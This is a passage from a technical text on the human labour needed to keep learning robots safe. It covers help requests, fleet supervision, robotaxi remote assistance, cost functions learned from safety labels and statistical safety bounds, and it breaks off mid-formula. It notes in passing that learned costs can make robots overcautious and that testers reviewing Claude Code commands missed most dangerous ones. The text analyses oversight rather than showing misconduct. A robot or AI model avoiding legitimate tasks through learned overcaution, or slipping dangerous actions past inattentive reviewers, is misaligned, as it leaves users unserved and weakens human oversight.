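A robot that decides when to request help can miss a danger or request help it does not need. Cai and colleagues give an example of each from a method that requests help when the policy is uncertain. In one drive, the car ahead suddenly turned right and the method did not request help, although the expert judged that the agent needed it. In another, the method requested help on a bend that the agent could already handle.

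Changing the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. Suppose the delivery robot makes 10,000 decisions in a week, 20 of them dangerous, and each call takes a person 30 seconds. The detection rates in the table are invented.

| When the robot calls | Dangers caught | Dangers missed | Needless calls | Human time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only when very unsure | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 minutes |
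| When fairly unsure | 16 | 4 | 184 | 1.7 hours |
| At the slightest doubt | 19 | 1 | 980 | 8.3 hours |

Moving from the second row to the third catches three more dangers but takes 6.7 more hours, or over two hours per danger. The extra time is still worthwhile if each danger might put a pedestrian in hospital. A needless call for help wastes half a minute but gives the robot an extra example of correct behaviour.

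As with the Blocker, a missed danger enters the training data as acceptable behaviour. If the network that decides when to call for help learns only from past takeovers, it gets no example of this kind of danger and will probably miss the next one. Human-gated learning has the same problem when the supervisor's attention lapses, but an attentive supervisor can notice a danger that the robot cannot recognise. For this reason, Peng and colleagues prefer human-gated learning when people are exposed to the risk, for example inside a self-driving car.

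Even so, a designer cannot just choose the most cautious setting, because almost a thousand needless calls a week may make the supervisor less attentive, as repeated approval requests did to the testers of Claude Code. The better solution is a more accurate signal, which reduces both kinds of error at once.

### Sharing a few people among many robots

When several robots share the same human helpers, someone or something has to decide which robot to help first. Hoque, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Fleet-DAgger*, studied this problem for robots that all run the same policy, so a correction to one improves them all. At every step, their algorithm gives each robot a priority score and sends any free person to the highest-scoring robot that has no helper. A robot with a score of zero gets no help even if people are free. Each takeover also has a minimum length, which stops people from switching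 between robots too quickly.

Their preferred rule ranks the robots in this order:

1. Robots that have already broken a constraint, such as a walking robot that has fallen over, and need a person to reset them.
2. Robots whose policy is uncertain what to do.
3. Robots with a high estimated chance of breaking a constraint soon.

Early in training, the rule leaves fallen robots where they are. They would soon fall again, so people's time is better spent teaching the robots still standing.

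To compare rules, Hoque and colleagues introduced the return on human effort:

ROHE = (M / N) × total reward / (1 + human time),

for M people and N robots. In their simulations, each completed task earned a reward of 1 and human time was counted in hundreds of steps. If 100 robots with 10 supervisors complete 500 tasks using 49 units of human time, the ROHE is 0.1 × 500 / 50 = 1. If the same output later takes only 24 units, it is 2. A rising figure means that the robots' output is growing faster than the help they receive.

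The main experiments used 100 simulated robots, with 10 trained programs acting as supervisors. The preferred rule achieved up to 8.8 times the return on human effort (ROHE) of the alternatives. After training, the researchers ran the policies for another 10,000 steps without corrections. The humanoid robots trained under the preferred rule fell 289 times in total, compared with 570 times for those trained under a rule that put uncertainty first and 11,925 times for those trained only on recorded demonstrations.

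However, ROHE measures productivity, so a violation lowers it only through lost work and reset time. On a task in which a robot hand turns a cube, the preferred rule produced a policy with 6,033 successes and 2,344 drops. An adapted version of ThriftyDAgger had 4,296 successes and 1,398 drops, fewer drops both in total and per success. If each drop were a collision, the less productive policy would be better. Assigning people at random produced the most successes on this task, 7,360, but also the most drops.

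In a physical test with four robot arms and two people, the preferred rule performed only slightly better. One likely reason is that people are less predictable than programs. If a person sometimes pushes a block from the left and sometimes from the top, the policy becomes uncertain between two good actions and requests help it does not need.

### How many robots one person can serve

The limit depends on how often each robot calls and how long each call lasts. If a robot makes r calls an hour and each takes h hours, including the time to switch attention, one person can serve at most

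n = 1 / (r × h)

robots. With two calls an hour of three minutes each, this gives 1 / (2 × 0.05) = 10. By the same reasoning, the participants with three simulated arms, who were busy for 51% of the time, could have served fewer than six.

A person working at this limit will sometimes leave robots waiting. In the example, each robot needs help 10% of the time. If the calls are independent, two or more of the ten robots will need help at the same moment about 26% of the time. With five robots per person, this falls to 8%. Pooling the supervisors helps more. If ten people share 50 robots, still five per person, more than ten robots will need help at once less than 1% of the time.

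But a single cause often makes many robots call for help at once. If a street festival stops 40 of the 50 robots, the ten people have to answer them in four rounds, and the last ten robots wait nine minutes. Hoque and colleagues saw a more extreme overload when they gave 100 simulated walking robots a single supervisor. The robots fell faster than the supervisor could reset them, which left no time for teaching. Yet going from 25 to 50 supervisors barely increased the number of completed tasks, and ten gave the highest ROHE.

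A delivery robot that can stop safely loses only time by waiting for a human to help. Remote supervision therefore works for dangers that the robot recognises early enough to stop. The robot has to handle other dangers by itself, such as being about to hit a child, because it cannot wait even a few seconds for a response.

If the ratio of robots to people stays fixed, annotation labour grows in proportion to the fleet. It grows more slowly only if each robot asks for help less often or each request takes less time. Experiments on real robots show that human corrections can reduce the help a robot needs for a single task.

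### Robots trained with human corrections

In *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained robot arms to insert memory cards, assemble furniture and fit a car dashboard. Their system, HIL-SERL, starts each task with 20 to 30 human demonstrations and a classifier that recognises success, whose training examples usually take about five minutes to collect. The robot then practises while an operator watches and takes over with a hand-held controller when the robot gets stuck. HIL-SERL uses these corrections as experience for reinforcement learning, so the policy can become better than the operator, whereas HG-DAgger simply copies them.

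Most tasks took between 1 and 2.5 hours of training, and fitting a timing belt took six. Each finished policy succeeded in all of its 100 trials. Imitation policies, most of them trained by HG-DAgger with a similar amount of human help, averaged 49.7%. The share of steps under human control fell to zero during training. The corrections mattered more than extra demonstrations. With 200 demonstrations and no corrections, the memory-card policy succeeded in 48% of trials and the dashboard policy in none.

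Training all twelve skills took about 24 hours, a modest amount of labour, but each new skill needed its own session. The corrections taught the robots to succeed at their tasks, but safety during practice came mainly from other sources. For tasks involving contact, engineers had programmed the arm's controller to limit its movements, so the robots did not have to learn that constraint from people.

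The company Physical Intelligence applied corrections to a much more general model, which turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π∗0.6*, describe its training method, RECAP:

1. The robot attempts a task, and people record whether each attempt succeeded. An expert sometimes takes over to correct a mistake.
2. A second network learns from all the attempts to predict how far the robot is from success. An action that brings success closer than expected counts as good.
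3. The model trains on good and bad actions alike, each with a marker showing which it is. In use, the model always receives the "good" marker.

Because the robot also learns from its own unaided attempts, nobody has to correct every mistake. On some of the hardest tasks, RECAP more than doubled the number of completed tasks per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. One robot made espresso drinks for 13 hours straight. But the model had first trained on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations, and even 10,000 hours is almost five years of full-time work for one person. That work is needed only once if the model transfers well to new tasks. As with HIL-SERL, the results measure how often the robot failed at its task and don't cover whether it endangered anyone.

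Later work spreads this labour over more robots but has not removed it. *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) describes LWD, a method that combines the experience of several deployed robots. *Physical AI* (2026) notes that collecting data in batches, as RECAP does, lets engineers check a new policy before the next round and gives them a chance to find new unsafe habits. But *ReF-HIL* (2026), a more recent method for learning from corrections, still began each of its five tasks with 20 human demonstrations and then needed a person to correct the robot during practice.

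### Remote assistance for robotaxis

Robotaxi fleets are the largest that call on people for help. In February 2026, Waymo, which operates in several American cities, had about 70 remote assistance agents on duty at any given time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles (Waymo, 2026). That is about 43 vehicles per agent, a much higher ratio than in the experiments.

| Setting | Robots | People on duty | Robots per person |
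|---|---|---|---|
| Fleet-DAgger, physical arms | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| ThriftyDAgger, user study | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Fleet-DAgger, simulation | 100 | 10 (programs) | 10 |
| Waymo, February 2026 | 3,000 | about 70 | 43 |

Waymo has fewer vehicles per agent when the count includes all shifts. Keeping 70 agents on duty around the clock takes 294 forty-hour jobs, or one for every ten vehicles. With over 400,000 rides a week, that is an average of at most 1.8 minutes of agent time per ride, including time spent waiting for calls.

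The work also differs from a takeover because Waymo's agents advise the car but do not steer it, according to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026). Aurora, which develops self-driving lorries, gave a similar account in replies published by the office of US senator Ed Markey, saying that its software follows a suggestion only if it can find a safe way to do so. Tesla's remote staff, by contrast, occasionally drive a car themselves at up to 10 miles per hour, according to a republished report by The Verge (2026). Giving a short answer takes less time than steering a vehicle out of trouble, which partly explains how one agent can serve so many cars.

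Waymo has not made public how often its cars ask for help. It told Markey that it keeps detailed records but declined to give the number of requests per mile, calling it "not material", according to another republished Verge report (2026). Without that number, outsiders cannot tell whether 70 agents are struggling to keep up or mostly waiting for requests. Markey's office (2026) found that safety practices for remote assistance varied widely across the industry.

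Remote assistance figures measure how much a service depends on people, not how much its software learns from them. Fleet-DAgger distinguishes between help that updates the policy and help that only gets a robot moving again. If an agent confirms that a lane is closed and nobody adds the answer to the training data, the next car may need the same help. A company can also improve its figures by keeping its cars away from difficult streets. A car that fails to recognise a danger does not request help, which also makes the figures look better.

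## Learning a cost function from safety labels and comparisons

People can give safety labels and preference comparisons from recordings, whereas takeovers and calls for help need a person on duty while the robot moves. A training algorithm fits a cost function to these judgements, and constrained training uses it instead of one written by an engineer. The feedback comes too late to prevent any accident in the recordings, but the cost function can keep constraining policies after people stop giving feedback. How much they have to watch depends mainly on whether one judgement can cover a whole delivery or each step needs its own.

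### From verdicts on segments to a cost for each step

Constrained training needs a cost for every step, while a person would rather judge longer stretches. Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri (2024), in *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL*, connect the two with a method called RLSF, short for Reinforcement Learning from Safety Feedback. It repeats four steps:

1. The current policy produces a batch of trajectories.
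2. An evaluator watches some of them, divided into segments of k steps, and marks a segment unsafe if it contains at least one unsafe step.
3. A neural network learns from the labels to estimate p(s, a), the probability that action a is safe in state s. A step with p below ½ costs 1, and any other step costs 0.
4. Lagrangian training improves the policy under these costs and a cost threshold that the designer already knows.

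Under the evaluator's rule, a segment is safe only if every step in it is safe, so the probability of a "safe" verdict is the product p₁ × p₂ × … × p_k. Training the network to make the evaluator's verdicts as probable as possible works for safe segments, because the logarithm of a product is a sum and every step's p rises. But for an unsafe segment, the loss is −log(1 − p₁p₂…p_k), which is hard to optimise when k is large. If an untrained network gives each of 500 steps a p of 0.9, the product is about 10⁻²³. The segment already counts as almost certainly unsafe, so the verdict barely changes the network. If every p is close to 1, the loss becomes very large. Chirra and colleagues found that the gradients used to update the network quickly vanished or exploded.

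RLSF therefore replaces 1 − p₁p₂…p_k with (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p_k), which amounts to giving every step its segment's label. The network now only has to classify single steps. Truly unsafe steps always get the right label, while harmless ones sometimes get the wrong one. With enough data, the best estimate is

p(s, a) = n_safe / (n_safe + n_unsafe),

where n_safe and n_unsafe count how often the step appeared in segments with each verdict.

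### Why harmless steps look unsafe

Suppose a ten-step segment shows two seconds of the delivery robot's driving, and the robot's only mistake is touching a pedestrian on the seventh step. The evaluator marks the segment unsafe, so RLSF wrongly labels the other nine steps unsafe too. Driving along an empty pavement is still classed as safe, because it also appears in hundreds of segments without a contact. But slowing down at the edge of a crowd may be classed as unsafe. If it appears in 20 segments and 12 of them contain a contact somewhere, its p is 8/20, or 0.4, and the robot incurs a cost for slowing down near people. The robot can most easily avoid this cost by staying away from crowds, even when a customer is standing in one.

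Longer segments make the problem worse. If unsafe steps occurred at random, a harmless step in a ten-step segment would get a "safe" label only when the other nine steps were also safe. Once more than 7.4% of steps are unsafe, this happens less than half the time, and the cost function classifies every harmless step as unsafe. For a 500-step segment, the threshold is 0.14%. Real violations tend to cluster, so the real thresholds are higher. Even so, Chirra and colleagues had to use single-step labels in their driving simulator, because an untrained car was so unsafe that an evaluator would have marked every long segment unsafe.

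The bias at least favours caution. If the learned cost function flags every truly unsafe step, the learned cost is never lower than the true cost, so a policy that stays within the threshold on the first also stays within it on the second. This guarantee assumes that the evaluator makes no mistakes, that the labels cover every state and action, and that the network reaches the best possible estimate. The first assumption is stricter than necessary, because p is in effect a vote, and missed violations do no harm as long as the evaluator catches that kind of violation more than half the time. But the testers who reviewed commands in Claude Code caught only about 14% of the dangerous ones, so a cost function trained on their verdicts would have counted those commands as safe.

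The guarantee did not hold exactly in the experiments. In the Point Circle task, a simple simulated robot must drive in a circle without crossing two boundaries. The threshold was zero, but the trained policies broke the constraint on 1.9% of steps. The best policy trained with the true cost function still broke it on 0.4% of steps, so imperfect optimisation explains some of the violations.

Excessive caution can also persist because the policy avoids places where the learned cost is too high, so no new labels arrive to correct it. Costs that are too low do get corrected, since the policy goes there and the evaluator sees and labels the violations. Chirra and colleagues suggest this as one reason why agents became overcautious when the algorithm discarded older labels. They also tried raising the threshold to compensate for the bias, which improved the reward on one task. But the safety guarantee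 holds only if the increase is no larger than the bias, which nobody knows in advance.

### From 890 verdicts to 7.9 million

The number of verdicts depended far more on the length of the segments than on the number of trajectories:

| Simulated task | Trajectories shown | Steps in each | Verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point Circle | 890 | 500 | 890 |
| Two-legged walker with a speed limit | 4,170 | 1,000 | 4,170 |
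| Car on a blocked road | 6,242 | 100 | 624,000 |
| Car Goal | 3,867 | 1,000 | 3.9 million |
| Point Goal | 7,892 | 1,000 | 7.9 million |

In the two Goal tasks, the robot drives to a series of targets among small obstacles. A collision lasts only a moment, so a single label for 1,000 steps does little to show where it happened. When Chirra and colleagues tried longer segments in Point Goal, the learned cost became much too high and performance dropped. With a label for every step, RLSF averaged a cost of 35.1 against a threshold of 40 and earned almost as much reward as the best policy trained with the true cost function.

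A person who took 0.8 seconds per verdict, as the human overseer in Pong did, would need about 73 days without a break, or 44 forty-hour weeks, to give 7.9 million verdicts. Watching the recordings at five steps a second and pressing a key at every collision would take about 440 hours. Point Circle would take much less time because it needs only 890 verdicts, but each covers a 500-step run, which nobody can judge in under a second. Watching all of those runs at five steps a second would take about 25 hours.

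In every RLSF experiment, a program that knew the true cost function, rather than a person, supplied the labels. The counts therefore show how much information the algorithm needed, but not whether people could have provided it. Chirra and colleagues acknowledge that human feedback is often noisy and that the method still needs to be tested with real people.

### Asking only about unfamiliar situations

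The policies produced roughly ten thousand trajectories per task, but RLSF reduced the labelling by showing the evaluator only those with enough new states. It converts each state into a short binary code, chosen so that similar states usually share a code, and counts a state as new if its code has not appeared in any trajectory shown so far. As the policy stabilises, it reaches fewer new states, so RLSF asks for labels less often without needing a fixed schedule.

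On one task, this rule produced better policies with about 1,950 questions than other rules did with 2,000. The other rules chose trajectories at random or chose those the network was least certain about. A separate check confirmed that the network was less accurate on new trajectories than on familiar ones, so new trajectories were the right ones to ask about.

With this rule, annotation labour depends on how much the robot's situation changes, not on how long it operates. A robot on a settled route would need almost no new labels, but it would need more if it moved to a hospital. However, the rule uses only states, so a dangerous new action in a familiar place does not trigger a request for labels. Chirra and colleagues tried including actions, but performance got worse. The rule can also miss a new state that shares a code with an old one. If the code does not distinguish a crouching child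 from a litter bin the robot has already seen, the first crouching child goes unlabelled.

### Reusing a learned cost on a different robot

If a cost function learned on one robot also works for others, people need to label only once. Ray and colleagues had conjectured that constraints transfer well. To test this, Chirra and colleagues learned a cost function with the simple Point robot, froze it, and used it to train a four-legged robot called Doggo from scratch, with no new labels.

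| Doggo's task | Measure | Trained with true cost | Trained with transferred cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | Reward | 2.69 | 2.00 |
| Circle | Steps in violation | 0.63% | 0.18% |
| Goal | Reward | 1.45 | 1.20 |
| Goal | Cost (threshold 40) | 40.9 | 37.3 |

Doggo was slightly safer with the transferred cost function than with the true one but earned somewhat less reward, as would be expected if the transferred function were overcautious. With only three training runs per setting, some of the difference may be noise. For the Goal task, transferring the cost function avoided collecting millions of verdicts a second time.

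The transfer worked partly because Chirra and colleagues gave the cost network only readings from the sensors that detect the surroundings, leaving out the robot's own speed and acceleration. A network with these inputs can learn a rule against touching obstacles, but not a rule about how fast to pass a pedestrian, because that depends on the robot's speed and how quickly it can stop. The experiment changed the robot's body but not its task, so it doesn't show whether a learned constraint transfers between tasks.

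### Comparisons and rare, large costs

Someone who can't decide whether a run was acceptable may still know which of two runs was safer. The usual way to turn such choices into a cost function is the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that

P(τ₁ is judged safer than τ₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(C(τ₁) − C(τ₂))),

where C is the learned total cost of a run. Two runs with equal costs give a probability of 50%, and costs of 1 and 3 give 88% in favour of the cheaper run. Training adjusts the costs until these probabilities match the choices people made.

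*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (Li, Ruan and Geng, 2026) points out that a cost function can rank every run correctly and still underestimate the danger. Suppose the delivery robot makes ten runs. Nine cost 10 each. In the tenth, it gets stuck in a crowd and keeps bumping into people, which costs 200. The average is 29, above a threshold of 20. Suppose the learned cost function gives the nine runs 10 each and the bad one 30. It gets every comparison right and puts every run on the correct side of the threshold, but its average is 12, so constrained training would accept the policy. More comparisons would hardly help, since the model already assigns a probability close to 1 to the bad run being worse. In safety problems, a few runs often cost far more than the rest because one accident tends to lead to others.

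The effect appeared in a simulated task of pressing the right buttons among obstacles. The standard model predicted the safety of runs with 82% accuracy, but the policy trained on it had a true cost of 50.8 against a threshold of 40. The policy's learned cost was almost exactly at the learned limit, so training did not push the policy to be more cautious. PbCRL, the method Li and colleagues propose, was slightly less accurate, at 80%, but its policy had a true cost of 37.5. Accuracy on held-out labels is therefore a poor test of whether a cost function will keep a policy safe.

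PbCRL uses a safety label for each run as well as the comparisons. It treats the label as a comparison with an imaginary run exactly at the threshold, whose learned cost is set to zero. Ordinary training pushes the costs of unsafe runs above zero, while PbCRL pushes them above a margin δ. Li and colleagues call the gap between zero and δ a dead zone. With δ = 1, an unsafe run with a learned cost of 1 gets an estimated 50% chance of being unsafe instead of 73%, and the upward push on its cost almost doubles, from 0.27 to 0.5. This raises the learned costs of unsafe runs and therefore the average.

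However, an "unsafe" label alone does not show whether a run should cost 30 or 200. Li and colleagues prove that the dead zone gives unsafe runs higher costs than ordinary training would, but not that these costs are correct. Of the margins they tried, δ = 1 gave the closest match to the true costs, while δ = 2 made the agent too cautious. They could measure the match because the simulator provided the true costs, which a designer with only human labels would not have.

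They also tested RLSF with the same total number of queries as the other methods. On the Goal task, it estimated a cost of about 90 for behaviour whose true cost was 8, and earned a quarter of PbCRL's reward. They attribute this to labels that covered long stretches of behaviour. In its original test, RLSF did well on a similar task but relied on millions of single-step labels.

### Labels collected before and during training

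PbCRL uses 18,000 of its 20,000 queries to train the cost function before the policy starts learning (offline), and the other 2,000 on the policy's runs while it learns (online). The online labels also adjust the dead zone δ, which grows if the cost function predicts fewer violations than the evaluator finds and shrinks if it predicts more.

The table shows the average true cost per episode for policies trained with different cost functions. In Push, the robot has to move a box to a target without hitting anything.

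| Source of the cost function | Goal (threshold 20) | Push (threshold 35) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard comparison model | 26.97 | 41.85 |
| PbCRL, offline labels only | 22.70 | 37.48 |
| PbCRL, offline and online labels | 18.50 | 34.86 |
| True cost function | 20.70 | 36.17 |

PbCRL met both thresholds only with the online labels. A likely reason is distribution shift as the policy improved. Without those labels, it missed at least one threshold even though the offline runs were unusually relevant, because they came from an agent trained on the same task with the true cost function. A designer who needs to learn the cost function would not have the true one.

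The result is limited evidence that annotation has to continue as the policy changes. In Push, the difference of 2.6 is smaller than the variation between training runs. Even the policy trained with the true cost function slightly exceeded both thresholds, so the small excess with offline labels is not entirely due to the labels. The experiment also stopped after training one policy in an unchanging environment, so it doesn't show whether the need for new labels would eventually fade.

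The online stage used a tenth of the queries. At a minute per query, a person would need 300 hours for the offline stage and 33 for the online stage. Retraining the robot nine times, with 2,000 new queries each time, would require as much labelling time as the offline stage. A program answered all the queries for the robot tasks, and PbCRL assumes the answers contain no errors.

Another way to limit distribution shift is to keep the policy close to the recorded behaviour. Gong, Varakantham and Kumar (2026), in *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback*, train a policy directly on a fixed set of recordings, without learning a cost function. People compare segments by how well the agent performs and separately label each segment safe or unsafe. These judgements can conflict, because a delivery robot that pushes through a crowd arrives sooner, so the algorithm treats the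 safety labels as a constraint and the comparisons as the goal. In driving tasks with real human feedback, its policies behaved safely more often than those from a method that first learned a reward and a cost function. It needed no further labels during training, but it produces no cost function to reuse on another robot.

### Spreading one verdict over a whole run

RLSF assigns equal blame to every step of an unsafe segment. In *TraCeS*, Low, Gong and Kumar (2026) try to identify the steps that were responsible. Their network gives each step a factor between 0 and 1, and the product of the factors so far is the estimated probability that the run has not yet broken the constraint. A step's cost is the negative logarithm of its factor.

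Suppose a ten-step run is unsafe, and the network gives nine steps a factor of 0.99 and one a factor of 0.05. The product is about 4.6%, so the network correctly predicts that the run is unsafe. The nine steps have a cost of 0.01 each and the other has a cost of 3.0, so one step accounts for nearly all of the run's cost. The network can find that step because steps like the other nine also occur in safe runs, and giving them low factors would make the predictions for those runs wrong. TraCeS fits the product directly, without RLSF's replacement formula. To avoid extremely small numbers, it adds the factors' logarithms and keeps each one at or above −7.

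The network also keeps a summary of the run so far, so the same step can be assigned a higher cost after a long series of near misses than at the beginning. This lets TraCeS learn the threshold from the verdicts too. The designer chooses only what share of runs must be acceptable, 90% in most of the experiments. The average total cost must be at most −log 0.9, or 0.105, which is stricter than the 90% target itself. If 95% of runs are certainly safe and the other 5% have an estimated 5% chance of being safe, the policy meets the target, but its average cost is 0.15, so the algorithm rejects it.

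With 1,000 labelled runs per task, TraCeS kept the average true cost below the hidden limit of 25 on all twelve simulated tasks. A simpler estimator, also without access to the cost function or the limit, did so on two. TraCeS selects the runs for labelling whose cost estimates are least certain. When runs were selected at random instead, it exceeded the limit on two tasks.

In the main experiments, each of these runs received more than one verdict. A program checked at intervals whether the run had broken the constraint yet, and on at least four tasks it did so every 20 steps. Since a violation cannot be undone, a person could supply all of these verdicts by marking when the run became unacceptable, but this is harder than judging the run as a whole. When each run had only one verdict, at its end, and there were five times as many runs, the agent's cost exceeded the limit on two of the four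 tasks tested, at 26.6 and 50.8.

Wrong labels can also push a policy over the cost limit. When Low and colleagues reversed 5% of the labels at random, a simulated one-legged robot's average cost rose from 18.0 to 33.9, though costs in the other three tasks stayed below the limit of 25. Human mistakes are probably less random, because a tired labeller may miss the same kind of brief collision every time.

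Low and colleagues also ran one of the few experiments in this area with a human labeller. The agent was a simulated two-legged runner that had to stay upright for 150 steps. The researchers switched off the reward, so the agent learned only from the person's labels of whether it had fallen. For each of three training runs, the person labelled 100 trajectories, which would take about 50 minutes at five steps a second. The person then judged ten test runs from each trained policy without knowing which method produced them. The agent stayed upright in 66.7% of runs with TraCeS, 50% with RLSF and 33.3% with the simpler estimator.

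TraCeS's lead over RLSF was five test runs out of thirty, which could easily be chance. A third of TraCeS's runs still ended in a fall, and a fall is much easier to recognise than passing too close to a child. The experiment shows that an agent can learn something from an hour of coarse human verdicts, but not that it can learn a constraint reliably.

### Guarantees from yes-or-no answers

None of these methods limits in advance how many labels people will have to give. Bennett, Misra and Kallus (2022), in *Provable Safe Reinforcement Learning with Binary Feedback*, prove such a limit for an algorithm called SABRE. It begins with a set of candidate safety rules and works as follows:

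1. Keep every rule that agrees with all the labels so far.
2. Allow only policies that are safe under every remaining rule.
3. Train one of these policies to reach states where the remaining rules disagree about some action.
4. Between runs, ask a person about the disputed actions in those states, and discard the rules that the answers contradict.
5. Repeat, and finally choose the allowed policy that earns the most reward.

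In the third step, the robot only has to reach the state, not take the disputed action, so it can learn that driving into a queue is unsafe without driving into one. This also avoids the long waits in *Trial without Error* for the agent to attempt something catastrophic.

The number of labels stays small because each useful answer eliminates many rules. Suppose the only unknown is how close the robot may pass to a person, and labels have shown that 1.5 metres is safe and 0.5 metres is not. Asking about the midpoint halves the range, so seven questions narrow it to under a centimetre and ten to about a millimetre. SABRE's problem is harder, but its label count grows similarly, with the logarithm of 1/ε, where ε is the largest acceptable shortfall in reward. Reducing ε from 0.1 to 0.01 roughly doubles the bound on the number of labels but increases the bound on the number of runs at least tenfold.

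The limit depends on several assumptions:

- The true safety rule is one of the candidates, and the set of candidates is not too flexible. Its VC dimension, the largest number of cases to which the rules can assign every possible pattern of verdicts, must be finite.
- The robot knows at least one safe policy from the start, such as standing still.
- As the remaining rules get closer to the true one, the share of states on which they disagree shrinks in proportion.
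- A limited number of policies can cover the states that all safe policies reach.
- The reinforcement learning algorithm can find a nearly optimal policy for any reward while trying only the allowed policies.

The person must also answer correctly every time, since a single wrong answer permanently discards the true rule. The delivery robot may not even have a safe starting policy, because standing still is dangerous on a level crossing. The safety guarantee holds only if the true rule is among the candidates and a safe policy is known, which Bennett and colleagues call a major limitation.

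In a test on a small artificial problem with five-step runs, SABRE took no unsafe actions and needed labels for only about 0.2% of the state–action pairs it encountered. But the bound on the number of labels grows with the square of the run length, so if everything else stayed the same, it would be 40,000 times as large for 1,000-step runs.

People can teach a safety constraint quickly if an engineer has already specified its form. In *Safe MPC Alignment with Human Directional Feedback*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2024) assume that the constraint is a weighted sum of known features with unknown weights. A person watches the robot and corrects it with directions such as "left" or "right", without saying how far it should move. Each correction narrows the range of possible weights. In user studies with two simulated games and a real robot arm that poured water, people taught the constraint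 with tens of corrections.

Xie and colleagues also prove an upper limit on the number of corrections if suitable weights exist. If none exist, the algorithm reports that the assumed form is wrong, so people can stop correcting a robot that cannot learn the constraint. The engineer then has to find better features, work that the number of corrections does not include.

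## Finding rare violations and showing that they are rare

The safer an agent becomes, the fewer violations it produces for people to label, as the careful Pong agent showed. Confirming that the agent is safe also becomes harder, because in a short test a robot that hits one pedestrian in 100,000 deliveries looks like one that never hits anybody.

### How many clean trials a safety claim needs

Suppose the delivery robot breaks its constraint on a fraction p of deliveries, and that deliveries are independent of each other. The chance of seeing no violations in n deliveries is (1 − p)^n. If a tester sees none, the 95% upper bound on p is the value at which such a clean record would occur only 5% of the time:

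(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms gives n log(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, log(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

According to the rule of three, if an agent makes n deliveries without a violation, the 95% upper confidence bound on its violation rate is about 3/n. After 300 clean deliveries, the rate could still be 1%. Lowering the bound to one in a million takes about 3 million clean deliveries, and a person checking them at five seconds each would need about 4,200 hours, or two years of full-time work.

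A single observed violation raises the bound from 3/n to about 4.7/n, where n is the number of deliveries, so a bound of one in a million takes 4.7 million deliveries instead of 3 million. A checker may also notice only a share h of the violations, in which case a clean record gives a bound of 3/(hn). If checkers noticed violations at the 13.6% rate at which testers refused dangerous commands in Claude Code, a bound of one in a million would take 22 million deliveries.

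The rule also assumes that the policy and its surroundings stay the same. Suppose the robot has its 3 million clean deliveries, and then 1% of its work moves to hospitals. The old trials put no limit on the violation rate there, so the proven bound for all deliveries rises from one in a million to about one in a hundred. Retraining has a similar effect, because the trials tested the old policy. Engineers' knowledge of the software may give them good reasons to think that a small update left most behaviour unchanged, but the trials are not evidence of that.

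### What driverless mileage can establish

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to safety*, asked how far self-driving cars would have to travel to demonstrate their reliability. American drivers were causing about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A self-driving car would need to travel 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate is no higher, according to an account of the work in *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*. This is the rule of three again, since 3 divided by 1.09 per 100 million is 275 million. A hundred cars averaging 25 miles per hour day and night would take twelve and a half years to drive that far. Paddock said in a statement quoted by Fortune (2016) that no developer had logged more than about 1.3 million miles at the time.

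Even a car exactly as safe as a human driver would pass this test only 5% of the time, because it would be involved in three deaths on average over that distance. Measuring an improvement takes even longer. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) cites an estimate from RAND, Kalra and Paddock's institute, that showing a 20% improvement would take 5 billion miles, but argues that the underlying statistics are inaccurate for small numbers of crashes.

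By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, close to the 275 million. The table compares their crashes, whoever was at fault, with the number expected from human drivers over the same distance in the same areas. The first three rows are calculated from Waymo's published differences and percentages.

| Outcome | Waymo | Human drivers (expected) |
|---|---|---|
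| Serious injury or death | about 3 | about 58 |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | about 80 | about 437 |
| Any reported injury | about 183 | about 1,024 |
| Injury in a pedestrian crash | 7 | 93 |

With only three serious crashes, chance could have affected the count, but the 95% upper bound is still only about eight over this distance, roughly a seventh of the human figure. This is strong evidence that the fleet has had far fewer serious crashes than average drivers on similar streets.

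Waymo's crash data do not show whether its cars cause fewer deaths. Waymo does not report fatal crashes separately because its cars have not driven enough miles to detect a significant difference. Its comparison also leaves out freeways, and the cities where it operates get little snow. Quartz (2026) reports that the cars travel only on urban roads that have been mapped in advance.

Waymo's figures also pool many versions of the software. Human drivers have about 0.21 serious crashes per million miles on these streets. If a new release drove 10 million miles without one, the upper bound on its rate would be 0.3 per million, so the clean record alone would not show that its rate was lower than the human one. That would take more than 14 million miles without a serious crash. Waymo therefore approves each release through separate tests. It uses the mileage afterwards to check that process,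 but by then the public has already been exposed to the risk.

Counting crashes also takes unusually little human labour. Crashes leave damage, sensor records and often a police report, so nobody has to watch 271 million miles of driving to find them. But if the delivery robot passes too close to a child without touching her, somebody has to review the recording to find out.

### Judging imagined behaviour

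A high ρ in the labour formula means a long wait for each new example of danger. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, avoid the wait by generating dangerous behaviour in a learned world model. Their method, ReQueST, works as follows:

1. Record trajectories in the real environment and train a world model on them.
2. Use the model to generate hypothetical trajectories that would be informative to label.
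3. Ask a person to mark each step as good, neutral or unsafe.
4. Train several networks to predict these labels, and return to step 2 until the person is satisfied with the predictions.
5. Deploy an agent that plans with the world model and the learned rewards.

For the delivery robot, step 2 might produce a clip in which the robot cuts through a queue of schoolchildren. The person marks the clip unsafe, and no child is put at risk because the clip is generated by a learned model. Counterfactual KKT also generates forbidden behaviour in a learned model, but it infers which trajectories are unsafe from their reward, whereas ReQueST uses a person's labels.

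The search for informative trajectories uses four criteria. Trajectories with the highest predicted reward expose behaviour that the networks wrongly approve of, and those with the lowest supply examples of danger. The other two criteria favour trajectories on which the networks disagree and trajectories unlike any labelled so far. For each criterion J, the search maximises

J(τ) + λ log p(τ),

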